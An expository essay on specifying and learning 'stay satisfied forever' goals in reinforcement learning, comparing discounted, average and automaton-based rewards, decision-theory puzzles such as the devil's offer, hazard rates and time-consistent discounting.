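Alur and colleagues show that discounted rewards fail this standard even when the goal is only to reach a state once. In a numerical version of their counterexample, an agent chooses between two doors. The fast door opens at once with probability 0.95 and otherwise jams forever. The slow door leads to a corridor, where the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through at each step. The slow door is certain to work eventually, so it is the better choice for the goal. But with a reward of 1 for arriving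 and γ = 0.99, the fast door has an expected discounted reward of 0.94 and the slow one only 0.09.

With γ = 0.99999, the slow door has a value of 0.99 and is the better choice. But if the chance of getting through the corridor is one in a million per step, the slow door's value falls back to 0.09.

Other reward functions don't help. Suppose nobody ever gets through the corridor and the fast door never jams. To match the goal, the reward must then give the fast door a higher value than the slow door, by some margin. If the corridor instead has a tiny chance of success at each step, and the fast door a tiny chance of jamming, the slow door becomes the better choice for the goal. But discounting gives little weight to anything that happens late, so if both chances are small enough, the values change by less than the margin and the fast door still has the higher value. Alur and colleagues note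 that this holds even for rewards that depend on the whole past.

They add that the proof is easy to adapt to the goal of staying safe forever. Suppose a greenhouse is at the right temperature and needs a new heater. The sturdy heater fails to start with probability 0.05, but once running it never breaks. The fragile heater always starts, but at each step it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking for good. The sturdy heater keeps the greenhouse warm forever with probability 0.95, and the fragile one with probability 0. If each satisfied step earns a reward of 1, γ = 0.99, and values are scaled so that permanent satisfaction is worth 1, the sturdy heater is worth 0.95 and the fragile one 0.99, so discounting favours the fragile heater. Since a broken heater stays broken, the example also shows that discounting fails for the persistence goal.

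### Plain averages

Average rewards work better. For the goal of reaching a state, Alur and colleagues give a reward of 0 at each step before arrival and 1 at each step from then on. For staying safe, they give 1 at each step until the first lapse and 0 afterwards. Every history then has an average reward of either 1 or 0, so the expected average is exactly the probability of meeting the goal. The slow door therefore has a value of 1 and the fragile heater a value of 0, as they should.

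Both schemes use a reward machine, a small automaton that records something about the past and gives rewards accordingly. Giving a reward of 1 for each satisfied step, without such a machine, is not enough for a persistence goal. As we saw, lapses at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on leave the average reward at 1. An agent that could have stayed satisfied throughout but lapses on this schedule therefore ties for best under this reward, even though it is certain to fail the goal.

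A fixed penalty for each lapse doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each lapse subtracts a million from the reward. By step 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, the agent has lost 41 million over 41 lapses. That averages less than 0.00004 per step, and the average keeps shrinking towards zero. Any fixed amount added or subtracted at each lapse disappears from the average in the same way.

The agent needs unlimited memory to lapse on this schedule, because it must time ever longer gaps. In a finite world, an agent with fixed memory that never stops lapsing does so in some fixed share of its steps, which lowers its average. Even then, as with SNSNSN…, a policy that is certain to fail can have the higher average. A boiler that shuts down for one step in every 200 averages 0.995, while the careful repair averages only 0.99.

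### Declaring "from now on"

Since a penalty can average out to zero, a lapse must have permanent consequences. Disqualifying the agent at its first lapse would be too strict, because a greenhouse that starts cold would fail at once. Allowing ten lapses would still fail a history with eleven, even if it then stayed satisfied forever, and allowing any number would again let rare lapses continue forever.

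The solution is to let the agent decide when the strict rule begins. At any step, besides its ordinary action, it may declare "from now on". The declaration has no effect on the world, but it changes the state of an automaton that determines the rewards:

| State of the automaton | Reward per step | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared | 0 | A declaration puts the agent in good standing |
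| In good standing | 1 | The first unsatisfied step disqualifies the agent |
| Disqualified | 0 | Nothing changes again |

A history's average reward is 1 if the agent makes the declaration and the state is satisfied at every step from then on, and 0 otherwise. A policy's expected average reward is therefore the probability that the agent makes the declaration and the state stays satisfied afterwards, which is at most the policy's probability of meeting the persistence goal.

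In a finite world, the best policies lose nothing by having to declare. A history that meets the goal eventually stays among satisfied states. With probability 1, the states and actions that keep recurring form what is called an end component, a region of the world in which the agent can remain with certainty if it chooses the right actions. The agent can declare when it enters such a region of satisfied states, and then stay there. The highest possible average therefore equals the highest possible probability of meeting the goal, and any policy that achieves this average is also best for the goal. The argument holds for all transition probabilities, so this translation is optimality-preserving. (If a world has infinitely many states, there may be no moment at which the agent can declare without risk.)

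If the agent declares as soon as the greenhouse is right, the quick repair scores 0.90 and the careful one 0.99. The boiler that shuts down every 200 steps scores 0, and so does the "patchy" repair, which both earlier step-by-step rewards overvalued.

The agent can also wait to see where it has ended up before making the declaration. Hahn and colleagues show how an earlier method, which Sadigh and colleagues proposed in 2014, can fail because it chooses in advance which cell to settle in. In their example, four cells form a square, and the agent starts in one corner. It can rest or move, and a move takes it to the neighbouring cell in its row or its column, with equal probability in the simplest case. The goal is to settle forever in either of the two cells next to the start without ever entering the opposite corner. An agent that moves once and then rests always succeeds. But the earlier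 method rewards settling in only one of the two cells, so an agent that lands in the other moves again. Half the time it enters the forbidden corner, and otherwise it returns to the start, which makes its overall chance of success only 2/3.

### Ending the run in success

Hahn and colleagues use automata with a single step of this kind, which they call a "guess". They turn the goal into one of reaching a state, which standard learning algorithms can handle, instead of averaging rewards. Each good step, here a satisfied step in good standing, ends the run in success with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ (zeta) is slightly below 1. Otherwise the run continues. The agent tries to maximise the probability that its run ends in success.

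If the agent stays in good standing forever, its run is certain to end in success sooner or later. If it is disqualified after k good steps, the run has already ended in success with probability

1 − ζᵏ,

and this is false credit, because such a history fails the goal.

| Good steps before the lapse | False credit at ζ = 0.99 | False credit at ζ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
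| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

A higher ζ reduces the false credit for any given k, but no ζ below 1 makes it small for every k. Hahn and colleagues prove that in each finite world, all values of ζ above some threshold give the right policies. It is enough that

(1 − ζ) × f < d,

where f is the largest number of good steps that any policy can expect before its fate is settled, and d is the gap between the best chance of success and the next best. This follows from the fact that 1 − ζᵏ is never more than k(1 − ζ). For the two heaters, f is about 10,000 and d is 0.95, so any ζ above about 0.9999 is safe. (In fact, 0.9981 is enough.) As Alur and colleagues point out, the threshold depends on the unknown probabilities, so the method doesn't meet their standard. They report that in practice people simply pick a large value.

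If some policy is certain to succeed, every ζ works in theory, because only such a policy can make a successful end certain. But learned estimates are less exact, so the choice of ζ can matter in practice. Hahn and colleagues tested this in a world where the agent chooses once between two chains of states. One chain consists of good steps but ends in failure, while the other has no good steps until it reaches lasting success. They trained a standard algorithm, Q-learning, on 20,000 runs of 80 steps for each value of ζ. At low values, it rated the two chains as equally good, so the resulting policy chose between them at random and succeeded half the time. As ζ rose, the success rate jumped from 0.5 to 1 once the algorithm's estimates for the two chains differed. Its estimate for the failing chain reached the true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

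When ζ is high, a successful run lasts a long time before the agent learns that it has succeeded: 10,000 good steps on average at ζ = 0.9999. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) therefore gives a reward of 1 at every good step, whether or not that step ends the run. The expected total reward, multiplied by 1 − ζ, is exactly the probability of ending in success, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

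They also show that this amounts to an unusual form of discounting, in which the weight of future rewards shrinks only when the agent earns one. The good steps are worth 1, ζ, ζ², ..., however many other steps come between them. Ordinary discounting with γ = 0.99 favoured the quick repair because the careful one takes ten steps longer. Here those ten steps don't reduce the weight of later rewards, so the careful repair beats the quick one by 0.99 to 0.90 at every ζ. The only fault of discounting that remains is that a long enough spell of satisfaction counts almost as much as an endless one.

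### Reward machines for any such goal

Some goals depend on the past in a way that no memoryless reward, which scores each step on its own, can capture. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. At each step on the road, the car can stay there or drive to the station, after which it returns to the road. A successful car stays on the road forever after its one visit, so its long-run average reward equals the reward for one step of staying on the road. A car that never visits the station has the same average, so every memoryless reward scores the two equally, even if the designer knows exactly how the world works.

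A reward machine with three states, for no visits, one visit and more than one, solves the problem by giving a reward of 1 only while the visit count is one. In these terms, the car's goal is to bring the count to one and keep it there, which is a persistence goal.

Le and colleagues prove that every goal temporal logic can express has an optimality-preserving translation into a reward machine with average rewards, which settles a question that Alur and colleagues had left open. Alur and colleagues had shown that, for the goal that p holds infinitely often, no single finite-memory machine works in every world if its only input is whether p holds at each step. The machines that Le and colleagues build also take the state of the world and the agent's action as input.

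They first suppose that the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. The designer can then work out the regions where the agent could stay forever and meet the goal, and choose one fixed plan of action for each. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent is in such a region and follows the plan. If the agent departs from the plan, the rewards stop permanently. Without a fixed plan, the agent could collect rewards without meeting the goal. For instance, if the goal is to keep going back to see family, the agent could earn the full reward by staying in a region from which a visit is always possible, without ever visiting. For a persistence goal, the plan replaces the declaration, because the strict rule begins automatically once the agent is somewhere it can stay satisfied.

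If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine records every transition that occurs and works out the regions from this record. Discovering a new transition cancels any earlier disqualification. A finite world has finitely many transitions, so this can happen only finitely many times.

The proof shows that a policy's average reward never exceeds its probability of meeting the goal, and that for every policy there is another whose average reward is at least the first policy's probability of meeting the goal. A policy that maximises average reward therefore also maximises the probability of meeting the goal, and a policy whose average reward is within 0.01 of the maximum has a probability of success within 0.01 of the maximum. The second result matters because training seldom finds an exactly optimal policy. However, the general machine can be exponentially large,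 and the proof covers only finite worlds whose state the agent can fully observe.

### Maxima and minima instead of sums

Another approach gives up adding or averaging rewards. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, study agents that must reach a target at some time and avoid hazards at all times, such as an aircraft that has to enter a region of airspace without crashing afterwards. Let r(s) be positive when state s is in the target, and q(s) positive when s is free of hazards. The value of a history is

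min{ largest r(s) at any step, smallest q(s) at any step },

which is positive exactly when the agent succeeds. A single bad moment makes it negative or zero, however many good steps surround it.

This goal doesn't require the agent to stay in the target, but we can define a similar value for the persistence goal. Let the margin m(s) be 1 minus the number of degrees by which the greenhouse differs from 20 °C, so that any temperature less than one degree off counts as satisfied. The value of a history is then

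V(h) = maxₙ minₜ≥ₙ m(sₜ),

the largest margin that it keeps from some step onwards. If the margins run −5, −2, 1, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6, 0.9 and so on, the value is 0.6. Rare lapses no longer average out, because if they never stop, they determine the minimum after every n.

In a finite world without chance, we can find the best policy in two stages. We first work out, for each state, the largest margin the agent could keep forever from there. The agent then heads for the reachable state where this margin is largest. Sharpless and colleagues similarly split their problem into avoiding hazards forever and reaching a state from which that is possible.

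Their agents also need memory. A robot may have to drive over a traffic cone to reach its target, which is worth doing only if it hasn't already reached the target. They therefore extend the state to include the best r and the worst q so far.

Chance causes more difficulty. A policy that is equally likely to get a margin of 1 or −0.5 has an expected margin of 0.25, which is higher than a guaranteed 0.2, but it fails half the time. Sharpless and colleagues prove their theorems for a world without chance, and their learning algorithm uses an approximation when the agent's actions or the world are random. The algorithm came first or second in all their main simulated tasks. When they added noise to the movements of a simulated running robot, the algorithm remained the best at reaching a target while avoiding hazards at every noise level except the strongest, where all the methods did equally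 badly.

### Learning in a single lifetime

Most learning algorithms for such goals repeatedly reset the world to its starting state, but a controller in a real greenhouse has only one endless run. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a controller can learn from that run if every state of the world can be reached from every other.

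An agent that is permanently disqualified in its first hour receives a reward of 0 forever and has nothing more to learn from, even if the greenhouse can always be warmed up again. Kazemi and colleagues therefore let the agent return the automaton, but not the world, to its starting state for a penalty. This is harmless if it happens only finitely often, because the beginning of a history doesn't affect whether it meets a persistence goal.

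The fine has to deter the agent from doing this forever. Suppose that a policy resets the automaton in a share p of its steps and pays a fine of F each time. Even if every other step earns 1, its average is at most

(1 − p) − pF.

If p is at least 0.05 for every policy that keeps resetting, a fine of 20 makes this negative, while an agent that stops resetting averages at least 0. Here p can't be arbitrarily small, because Kazemi and colleagues consider only policies that depend on the current states of the world and the automaton. They point out that an agent with unlimited memory could stay satisfied for one step and reset, then two steps and reset, then three, and so on. Its average fine would approach zero, and it would tie with an agent that stays satisfied forever. The fine needed also depends on the world's unknown probabilities. For both reasons, the method doesn't meet the strict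 standard, though it gives the right result for the kind of policy the learning algorithm produces.

The assumption about the world also excludes the two repairs, because no action can restore a ruined boiler. In the worlds the theorem covers, the best chance of meeting a persistence goal is always 0 or 1.

### How much data is enough

An agent with a correct reward still has to find the best policy from experience. Le and colleagues prove that it can do so in the limit by solving a series of ordinary discounted problems. In round k, a standard algorithm looks for a good policy with discount factor 1 − 1/k. With probability at least 1 − 1/k², it finds one whose value is within 1/k of the best. The failure probabilities add up to at most about 1.6, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. After the last failure, once the discount factor is high enough and the allowed error small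 enough, every policy found has the best possible average reward. Combined with their reward machines, this method gives a learner that reaches a best policy for the persistence goal with probability 1.

The learner can't tell when it has found a nearly best policy. For continuous objectives, a number of samples known in advance is enough to find one with high probability. Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm can offer such a guarantee for the goal of staying safe forever. They also cite a result by Yang and colleagues that, among temporal-logic goals, the guarantee is possible only for those whose outcome is always decided within a fixed number of steps, which excludes the persistence goal.

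This is the same obstacle as with the two boilers, where watching for a million steps would seldom reveal which one can break. Allowing more steps doesn't help, because the chance of breakdown could be even smaller, and we would again seldom see the difference.

The guarantee becomes possible if the agent knows something about the probabilities in advance. Alur and colleagues mention algorithms that rely on knowing the smallest nonzero probability in the world, and another that relies on knowing which transitions are possible. Suppose the agent knows that any boiler that can break does so with a chance of at least 1 in 1,000 per step. Then 10,000 steps without a breakdown are strong evidence that a boiler can't break, because one that could would last that long less than once in 20,000 trials.

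## When no policy is best, or all policies tie

Maximising the probability of lasting satisfaction works only if some policy is best and the policies don't all tie. In a finite world a best policy always exists, but every policy may have a probability of zero, in which case the goal gives no reason to prefer one to another. In an infinite world there may be no best policy.

### The devil's offer

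Futility Closet's *The Devil's Game* (2012) retells a puzzle that Edward Gracely published in 1988. Ms. C has died and gone to hell, where the devil lets her play a game of chance once. She goes to heaven if she wins and stays in hell forever if she loses. If she plays on day n, her chance of winning is n/(n + 1), which is 1/2 on the first day and 2/3 on the second. By day 365 it is about 0.997268, and waiting one more day would add only about 0.000007.

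Gracely's argument for waiting gives heaven infinite value, so even 0.000007 of that value outweighs a day of torment. A persistence goal leads to the same conclusion without infinite value. If reaching heaven for good is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, another day in hell doesn't reduce the utility, and it raises the chance of success. Waiting another day is always better, but someone who always waits never plays and ends up with 0.

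John Pollock had described a similar case in 1983. EverBetter wine improves for as long as it stays in the bottle, so an immortal owner who keeps waiting for it to improve never drinks it. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) adds the puzzle of Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve, who is expelled from the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham, 2010) makes the pieces worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion worth −10. Whatever Eve does about the other pieces, she gains 1/2 by taking the first, and the same reasoning applies to every later piece. But if she takes them all, she ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing them all.

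A version of the ideal learning agent AIXI can fail in the same way. Suppose its utility is 1 − 1/n if it first presses a button at step n, and 0 if it never presses it. At each step it takes the action that leaves the highest utilities within reach. Pressing the button at step n fixes the utility at 1 − 1/n, while waiting leaves values arbitrarily close to 1 within reach. The agent therefore always waits and gets 0.

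| Puzzle | Plan n | Value of plan n | Limit of the plans | Value of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's offer | Play on day n | n/(n + 1) | Never play | 0 |
| EverBetter wine | Drink in year n | Higher every year | Never drink | 0 |
| Satan's Apple | Take the first n pieces | 1 − 1/2ⁿ | Take every piece | −9 |
| AIXI's button | Press at step n | 1 − 1/n | Never press | 0 |

### What guarantees a best policy

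In every row of the table, the plans agree with the limit for more and more steps, but the value drops suddenly at the limit itself. Two conditions together rule this out and guarantee a best plan:

- The set of plans is *compact*, which means that from any endless sequence of plans we can pick out a subsequence that converges to a plan in the set.
- Utility never drops at a limit. If plans converge and their values approach some number, the limit plan is worth at least that number.

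To see why, take a sequence of plans whose values approach the lowest number that no plan exceeds. The first condition guarantees that a subsequence of these plans converges to a plan in the set. The second ensures that this limiting plan is worth at least that number, so no plan is better.

The set of policies is compact if the agent has finitely many actions to choose from at each step and the world has at most countably many states, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (2024) shows what can go wrong with infinitely many actions. In greenhouse terms, suppose a boiler has settings 0, 1, 2 and so on, and that setting j ruins it with probability 1/2^(j+1). An agent that uses settings k, k + 1, k + 2 and so on in turn faces a total risk of at most

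1/2^(k+1) + 1/2^(k+2) + … = 1/2ᵏ.

The agent can bring the chance of lasting forever as close to 1 as it likes by starting with a high enough k. No policy reaches 1, because every setting carries some risk. An agent that uses the same setting at every step is certain to ruin the boiler eventually.

Whether the second condition holds depends on the goal. The indicator utility of "always satisfied" meets it, because that utility can only jump up at a limit, so with finitely many actions a best policy exists. The persistence goal violates it, because successes that begin later and later converge to NNNN…, which is a failure. This goal only requires success eventually, so an agent can put it off without limit. Suppose a greenhouse is cold, and a repair begun at step n works forever with probability n/(n + 1), because each step of preparation removes another possible fault. There is then no best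 time to begin, because a later start is always more likely to work.

### Finite and infinite worlds

That greenhouse needs infinitely many states, one for each degree of preparation. In a finite world, preparation must stop helping at some point. If it stops helping after 100 steps, beginning at step 100 is a best policy.

In a finite world, success means entering a region of satisfied states where the agent can be sure of staying. If waiting brings the agent back to an earlier state, its options and chances are the same as before, so it has gained nothing. Some policy that looks only at the current state therefore does as well as any other. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2017), in *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs*, note that finite MDPs always have such a best policy for a broad class of goals that includes persistence. *Submixing and Shift-invariant Stochastic Games* (2014) gives a unified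 proof that covers these goals as well as average and discounted rewards.

In worlds with countably many states, a best policy may not exist, and a good one may need unlimited memory. Kiefer and colleagues construct a world in which every policy with finite memory has probability 0 of meeting a persistence goal, while a policy with unlimited memory has probability 1. Suppose an agent chooses one of infinitely many heaters each round, and heater i causes a brief lapse with probability 1/2ⁱ. If the agent uses heater i in round i, the expected number of lapses is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so the lapses are certain to stop. With finite memory, the risk in each round stays above some fixed positive level, so the lapses never stop. *Strategy Complexity of Point Payoff, Mean Payoff and Total Payoff Objectives* (2022) shows that a running total of rewards can't replace the missing memory.

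The problem is simpler if only finitely many states can follow each state. Kiefer and colleagues prove that policies without memory can then come as close as we like to the highest probability of meeting a persistence goal, and that if any policy reaches that probability, one without memory does too.

In the heater example, the agent needs no memory beyond a clock. The mathematician William Sudderth asked whether a clock is always enough for *limit-inferior* payoffs. These value an endless sequence of rewards by the lowest level that the rewards keep coming arbitrarily close to. If satisfied steps earn 1 and others earn 0, the payoff is 1 when the history meets the persistence goal and 0 otherwise. *Simplifying Optimal Strategies* (2018) describes someone who maximises this payoff as trying to get bad rewards only finitely many times.

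*Optimal markov strategies* (Sudderth, 2020) covers the corresponding limit-*superior* payoff, which is the level that rewards keep returning to. Sudderth proved that if a best policy exists from every state, then so does one that uses only the current state and a clock. For limit-inferior payoffs, Sudderth had shown this only for worlds where the agent makes choices in finitely many states. Mayr and Munday (2022) removed that restriction in *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs*. They also proved that a policy with only a clock can come close to the highest probability of meeting a persistence goal. For the goal of being satisfied infinitely often, however, Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2026) constructed a world in which no policy with only a clock comes close to the best. Their result, in *No good Markov strategies for Büchi objectives in countable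 MDPs*, settled a question from 1979.

### Choosing when nothing is best

These theorems simplify a best policy when one exists, but they don't help Ms. C. One reply is that she should settle for a nearly best policy. Meacham adopts a rule like this, which says that if no act is best, the agent may choose any act whose expected utility is within some tiny distance of the limit. With a tolerance of 0.001, Ms. C may play on day 999 or any later day. She gives up at most 0.001 of her chance of success, and her goal is otherwise unchanged.

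But if she applies the rule afresh each day, it never requires her to play, because planning to play tomorrow is always within the tolerance too. She has to pick a day and keep to it. (The procrastination paradox is a related trap for agents that reason about their own later choices.)

Arntzenius and colleagues therefore stress the value of binding oneself. If Eve can commit irrevocably to stopping after a million pieces, she can eat those and stay in the Garden. A plan she can revise won't help, because after a million pieces she has as much reason as ever to take another. If she can't bind herself and is sure that her present choice doesn't affect her later ones, they conclude that rationality requires her to take every piece. They blame her inability to bind herself, not her reasoning. Meacham rejects this defence, arguing that such a disaster can count against a decision theory even if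 it befalls only agents who can't bind themselves. Whoever is right, an agent that maximises one step at a time can fail completely at its own goal.

*Deciding and time* (2014) applies the same analysis to the devil's offer. Ms. C's commitment is easier to keep than Eve's, because Ms. C has to stick to her plan only until the day she plays, while Eve has to refuse pieces forever. Arntzenius and colleagues point out that if Eve had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of giving in at each later piece, she would be certain to take infinitely many. Ms. C can even benefit from a lack of discipline. If she plays on impulse with probability 0.001 each day, she is certain to play eventually, and her overall chance of winning is about 0.994.

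Discounting also gives Ms. C a best day to play. If reaching heaven on day n is worth γⁿ, she should maximise γⁿ × n/(n + 1). With γ = 0.999, the best day is day 31, when her chance of winning is 31/32, or about 0.97. She accepts a risk of about 3% of staying in hell forever to get out sooner.

In *Omega-Regular Reward Machines*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023) give an example in which maximising expected discounted reward puts the goal at risk. A robot has to patrol four rooms forever, and a dangling wire blocks the shortest route. Trying to fix the wire permanently disables the robot with probability 1/5, but success shortens every later round, and the expected discounted reward is higher if the robot tries. They instead maximise the probability of patrolling forever and use the discounted reward only to choose among policies that tie on that probability. This works in the robot's finite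 world but not for Ms. C, because no policy gives her the highest probability of success.

A mild dislike of delay is not enough to give her a best day to play either. The earlier utility gives a success with L unsatisfied steps a value of 1 − ε + ε/(1 + L). If playing on day n means n unsatisfied days, it is worth p − εp², where p = n/(n + 1). For any ε up to ½, this value keeps rising with n. Subtracting a fixed amount for each day of waiting does give her a best day. If the amount is 0.00001, she should play on day 315.

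### When nothing lasts

Suppose the greenhouse is at the right temperature but has a 1% chance of breaking down for good at each step. It lasts 1,000 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, and it lasts forever with probability 0. Under the persistence goal, it therefore ties with the earlier boiler that had a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking at each step, even though that boiler typically lasts ten million times as long.

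The chance of loss at a step, given that no loss has happened yet, is called the hazard. Satisfaction can last forever despite a hazard that never reaches zero, provided the hazard falls fast enough. If it is 1/(n + 1)² at step n, counting from 1, the chance of surviving the first n steps is

(1 − 1/2²)(1 − 1/3²) … (1 − 1/(n + 1)²) = (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)),

which approaches one half. If the hazard is 1/(n + 1), the chance of surviving n steps is 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero. In general, if no single hazard equals 1, the chance of lasting forever is above zero exactly when the hazards add up to a finite total. *Absorption in Time-Varying Markov Chains* (2020) gives a similar example, in which a system could leave its starting state at any step but stays there forever with probability 0.25.

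Growing reserves can make the hazard fall. Kiefer and colleagues mention a gambler who wins each bet with probability 0.6 and loses it with probability 0.4. Starting with ten coins and betting one at a time, the gambler goes broke with probability (2/3)¹⁰, or about 0.017. No amount of money removes the risk, but the fortune grows on average, and the risk shrinks fast enough to leave a 98% chance of never going broke.

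*Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes* (Tkachev and Abate, 2012) gives a test for whether a process has any chance of staying in a set of states forever. A set of states is *absorbing* if a process in the set is certain to stay there. Let A be a compact set of states, such as the temperatures from 19 °C to 21 °C, and suppose that a small change in the current state only slightly changes the probabilities of what comes next. Then the process has probability 0 of staying in A forever, whatever state it starts from, exactly when A contains no non-empty absorbing subset.

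If the weather can disturb the greenhouse by any amount, the temperature could leave the band from any point in it, so the band has no absorbing subset and the temperature is certain to leave eventually. If the disturbances are limited and the controller can always correct them before the temperature leaves the band, the band has an absorbing subset. The theorem doesn't apply to the gambler, because a fortune that can grow without limit doesn't stay within a compact set.

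Tkachev and Abate also show that if A has no absorbing subset, there are a number of steps m and a probability ρ below 1 such that, from every state, the chance of staying in A for m steps is at most ρ. The chance of staying for 10m steps is then at most ρ¹⁰, and the chance of staying forever is 0. The persistence goal allows the process to leave A and return, but it still requires the process to stay in A from some step onwards. The probability of that is 0 for each possible step, so the total probability is also 0.

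The result is very sensitive to small errors in a model. If a process is certain to stay in A forever, adding a fixed chance of being thrown out at each step, however small, lowers the probability of staying forever from 1 to 0. Any real boiler presumably has some chance of failing at each step, so a tie at zero may be the normal case for physical systems.

The way an objective adds up rewards can also cause a tie. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes an agent that can either find out whether an alarm will ever ring or play with a colourful display. The agent earns a bonus for each observation, and the bonus shrinks as that observation becomes more familiar. Over endless time, every policy earns an infinite total bonus and an average of zero per step, so neither measure favours any policy. Breaking such a tie requires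 a further choice about what to value. If we choose the total bonus over a fixed period of at least 64 steps, for example, the best policies all choose the display.

### Substitutes for "forever"

If no policy can make satisfaction last forever, we can rank policies by how long it lasts on average, or by the hazard that remains in the long run. In the table, the "gamble" breaks the boiler at once with probability 0.9, and otherwise leaves it with a hazard of 0.1% per step.

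| Policy | Chance of lasting forever | Expected steps until loss | Long-run hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady hazard of 1% | 0 | 100 | 1% |
| Gamble | 0 | 100 | 0.1% |
| Hazard 1/(n + 1) at step n | 0 | Infinite | 0 |
| Hazard 1/(n + 1)² at step n | 1/2 | Infinite | 0 |

Maximising *expected duration* changes the goal from lasting forever to lasting as long as possible on average. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million steps then counts the same as a thousand steps for certain. Expected duration is also infinite whenever satisfaction has some chance of lasting forever, so the quick and careful repairs tie despite their different chances of success.

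*Long-run hazard* makes the gamble better than the steady policy. The gamble has the higher chance of survival from step 255 onwards, since 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ then exceeds 0.99ⁿ. Like the persistence goal, this measure does not depend on any finite stretch of time, but it also leaves out the 90% chance of immediate ruin. Someone who adopts it cares how secure satisfaction is once it has survived for a long time, however unlikely that survival is.

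*Share of time satisfied* is useful only if the agent can recover from a loss. Otherwise, every policy that is certain to lose satisfaction for good has a long-run share of zero, so these policies tie again. With recovery, a boiler that runs for 100 steps on average and then takes 10 to repair is satisfactory 91% of the time. One that runs for 20 steps and takes 1 to repair reaches 95%, so it ranks higher even though it breaks down about five times as often. Using this measure changes the goal from never losing satisfaction again to losing it only briefly or rarely. The problem of having no best policy can also return. *Pathwise uniform value in gambling houses and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2015) notes that in the general decision problems it studies, there may be no policy with the highest long-run average, though some policy always comes as close as we like to the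 upper limit.

As with lexicographic utility, a designer can put the original goal first and use a substitute only to break ties. But a tiny change in the model can then change which measure determines the choice. If the repaired boiler never breaks, the careful repair is chosen because it scores 0.99 on the original goal and the other repair scores 0.90. If the boiler has a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking for good at each step, both repairs score 0 and the choice depends entirely on the substitute.

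Expected duration still ranks the careful repair above the quick one, with averages of about 990 million and 900 million satisfied steps, whereas long-run hazard would rank them equally. But expected duration agrees with the original goal here only because both repairs leave the same hazard. A third repair that worked with probability 0.40 and left a third of the hazard would average 1.2 billion steps, so expected duration would rank it first even though it fails more often than it succeeds.

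## Keeping the goal the same as time passes

"Stable" can mean that the satisfied state lasts or that the goal of staying in it lasts. A greenhouse, for example, can turn cold because its boiler breaks or because its controller is no longer set to keep it warm. The state sometimes outlasts the goal, as when a mild climate keeps an abandoned greenhouse warm. But staying satisfied usually takes a long series of decisions, so the agent must still have its original goal at step 1,000.

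### Time consistency

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a familiar example of a change of mind. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. Thirty days later, though they have learned nothing new, they would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow.

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that are easy to confuse:

- *Stationarity*: on any given day, moving both rewards equally far into the future doesn't change which one you prefer.
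- *Time invariance*: your preferences depend on how far away the rewards are, not on the date.
- *Time consistency*: you rank the same two dated rewards the same way on different days.

Any two of time invariance, stationarity and time consistency imply the third. For example, suppose that on Monday you prefer A on Wednesday to B on Thursday. Time invariance implies that on Tuesday you prefer A on Thursday to B on Friday. Your preference stays the same under stationarity if both are moved a day closer, so on Tuesday you still prefer A on Wednesday to B on Thursday, as time consistency requires.

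No single property implies another. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives an example in which someone's preferences about wine violate stationarity, although their present and future selves agree about whether to have wine on day 10.

Halevy offered students a choice between money at once and slightly more a week later, and the same choice with both payments four or five weeks further off. When those weeks had passed, the students chose again. At least half were time-consistent, meaning they made the same choice about the delayed payments as before. Only three-quarters of these had stationary preferences, meaning they initially chose the same way whether the payments were near or delayed. About half of the inconsistent students also had stationary preferences, so a special weakness for immediate rewards can't explain why those students changed their minds. Halevy suggests that some may have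 needed cash unexpectedly.

### A plan that fails on the day

Geometric discounting, the usual kind with a fixed γ, has all three properties. After k steps, the weights of all the remaining rewards have grown by the same factor, 1/γᵏ, so their ranking hasn't changed.

Hyperbolic discounting, which economists often use to describe people, gives a reward D steps away the weight 1/(1 + κD), where a smaller κ means a more farsighted agent. With these weights, the weighted rewards from endless satisfaction add up to infinity, so Lattimore and Hutter also consider a version that raises the denominator to a power above 1, such as 1/(1 + D)².

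Suppose a grower must decide on day 9 whether to save a store of fuel or burn it all. Saving it brings no enjoyment that day but keeps the greenhouse at the right temperature forever from day 10, which is worth 1 a day. Burning it all gives enjoyment worth 2 that day, but the greenhouse then stays cold forever.

| Judged on | Value of burning | Value of saving |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 2/10² = 0.020 | 1/11² + 1/12² + … ≈ 0.095 |
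| Day 7 | 2/3² ≈ 0.222 | 1/4² + 1/5² + … ≈ 0.284 |
| Day 8 | 2/2² = 0.500 | 1/3² + 1/4² + … ≈ 0.395 |
| Day 9 | 2/1² = 2.000 | 1/2² + 1/3² + … ≈ 0.645 |

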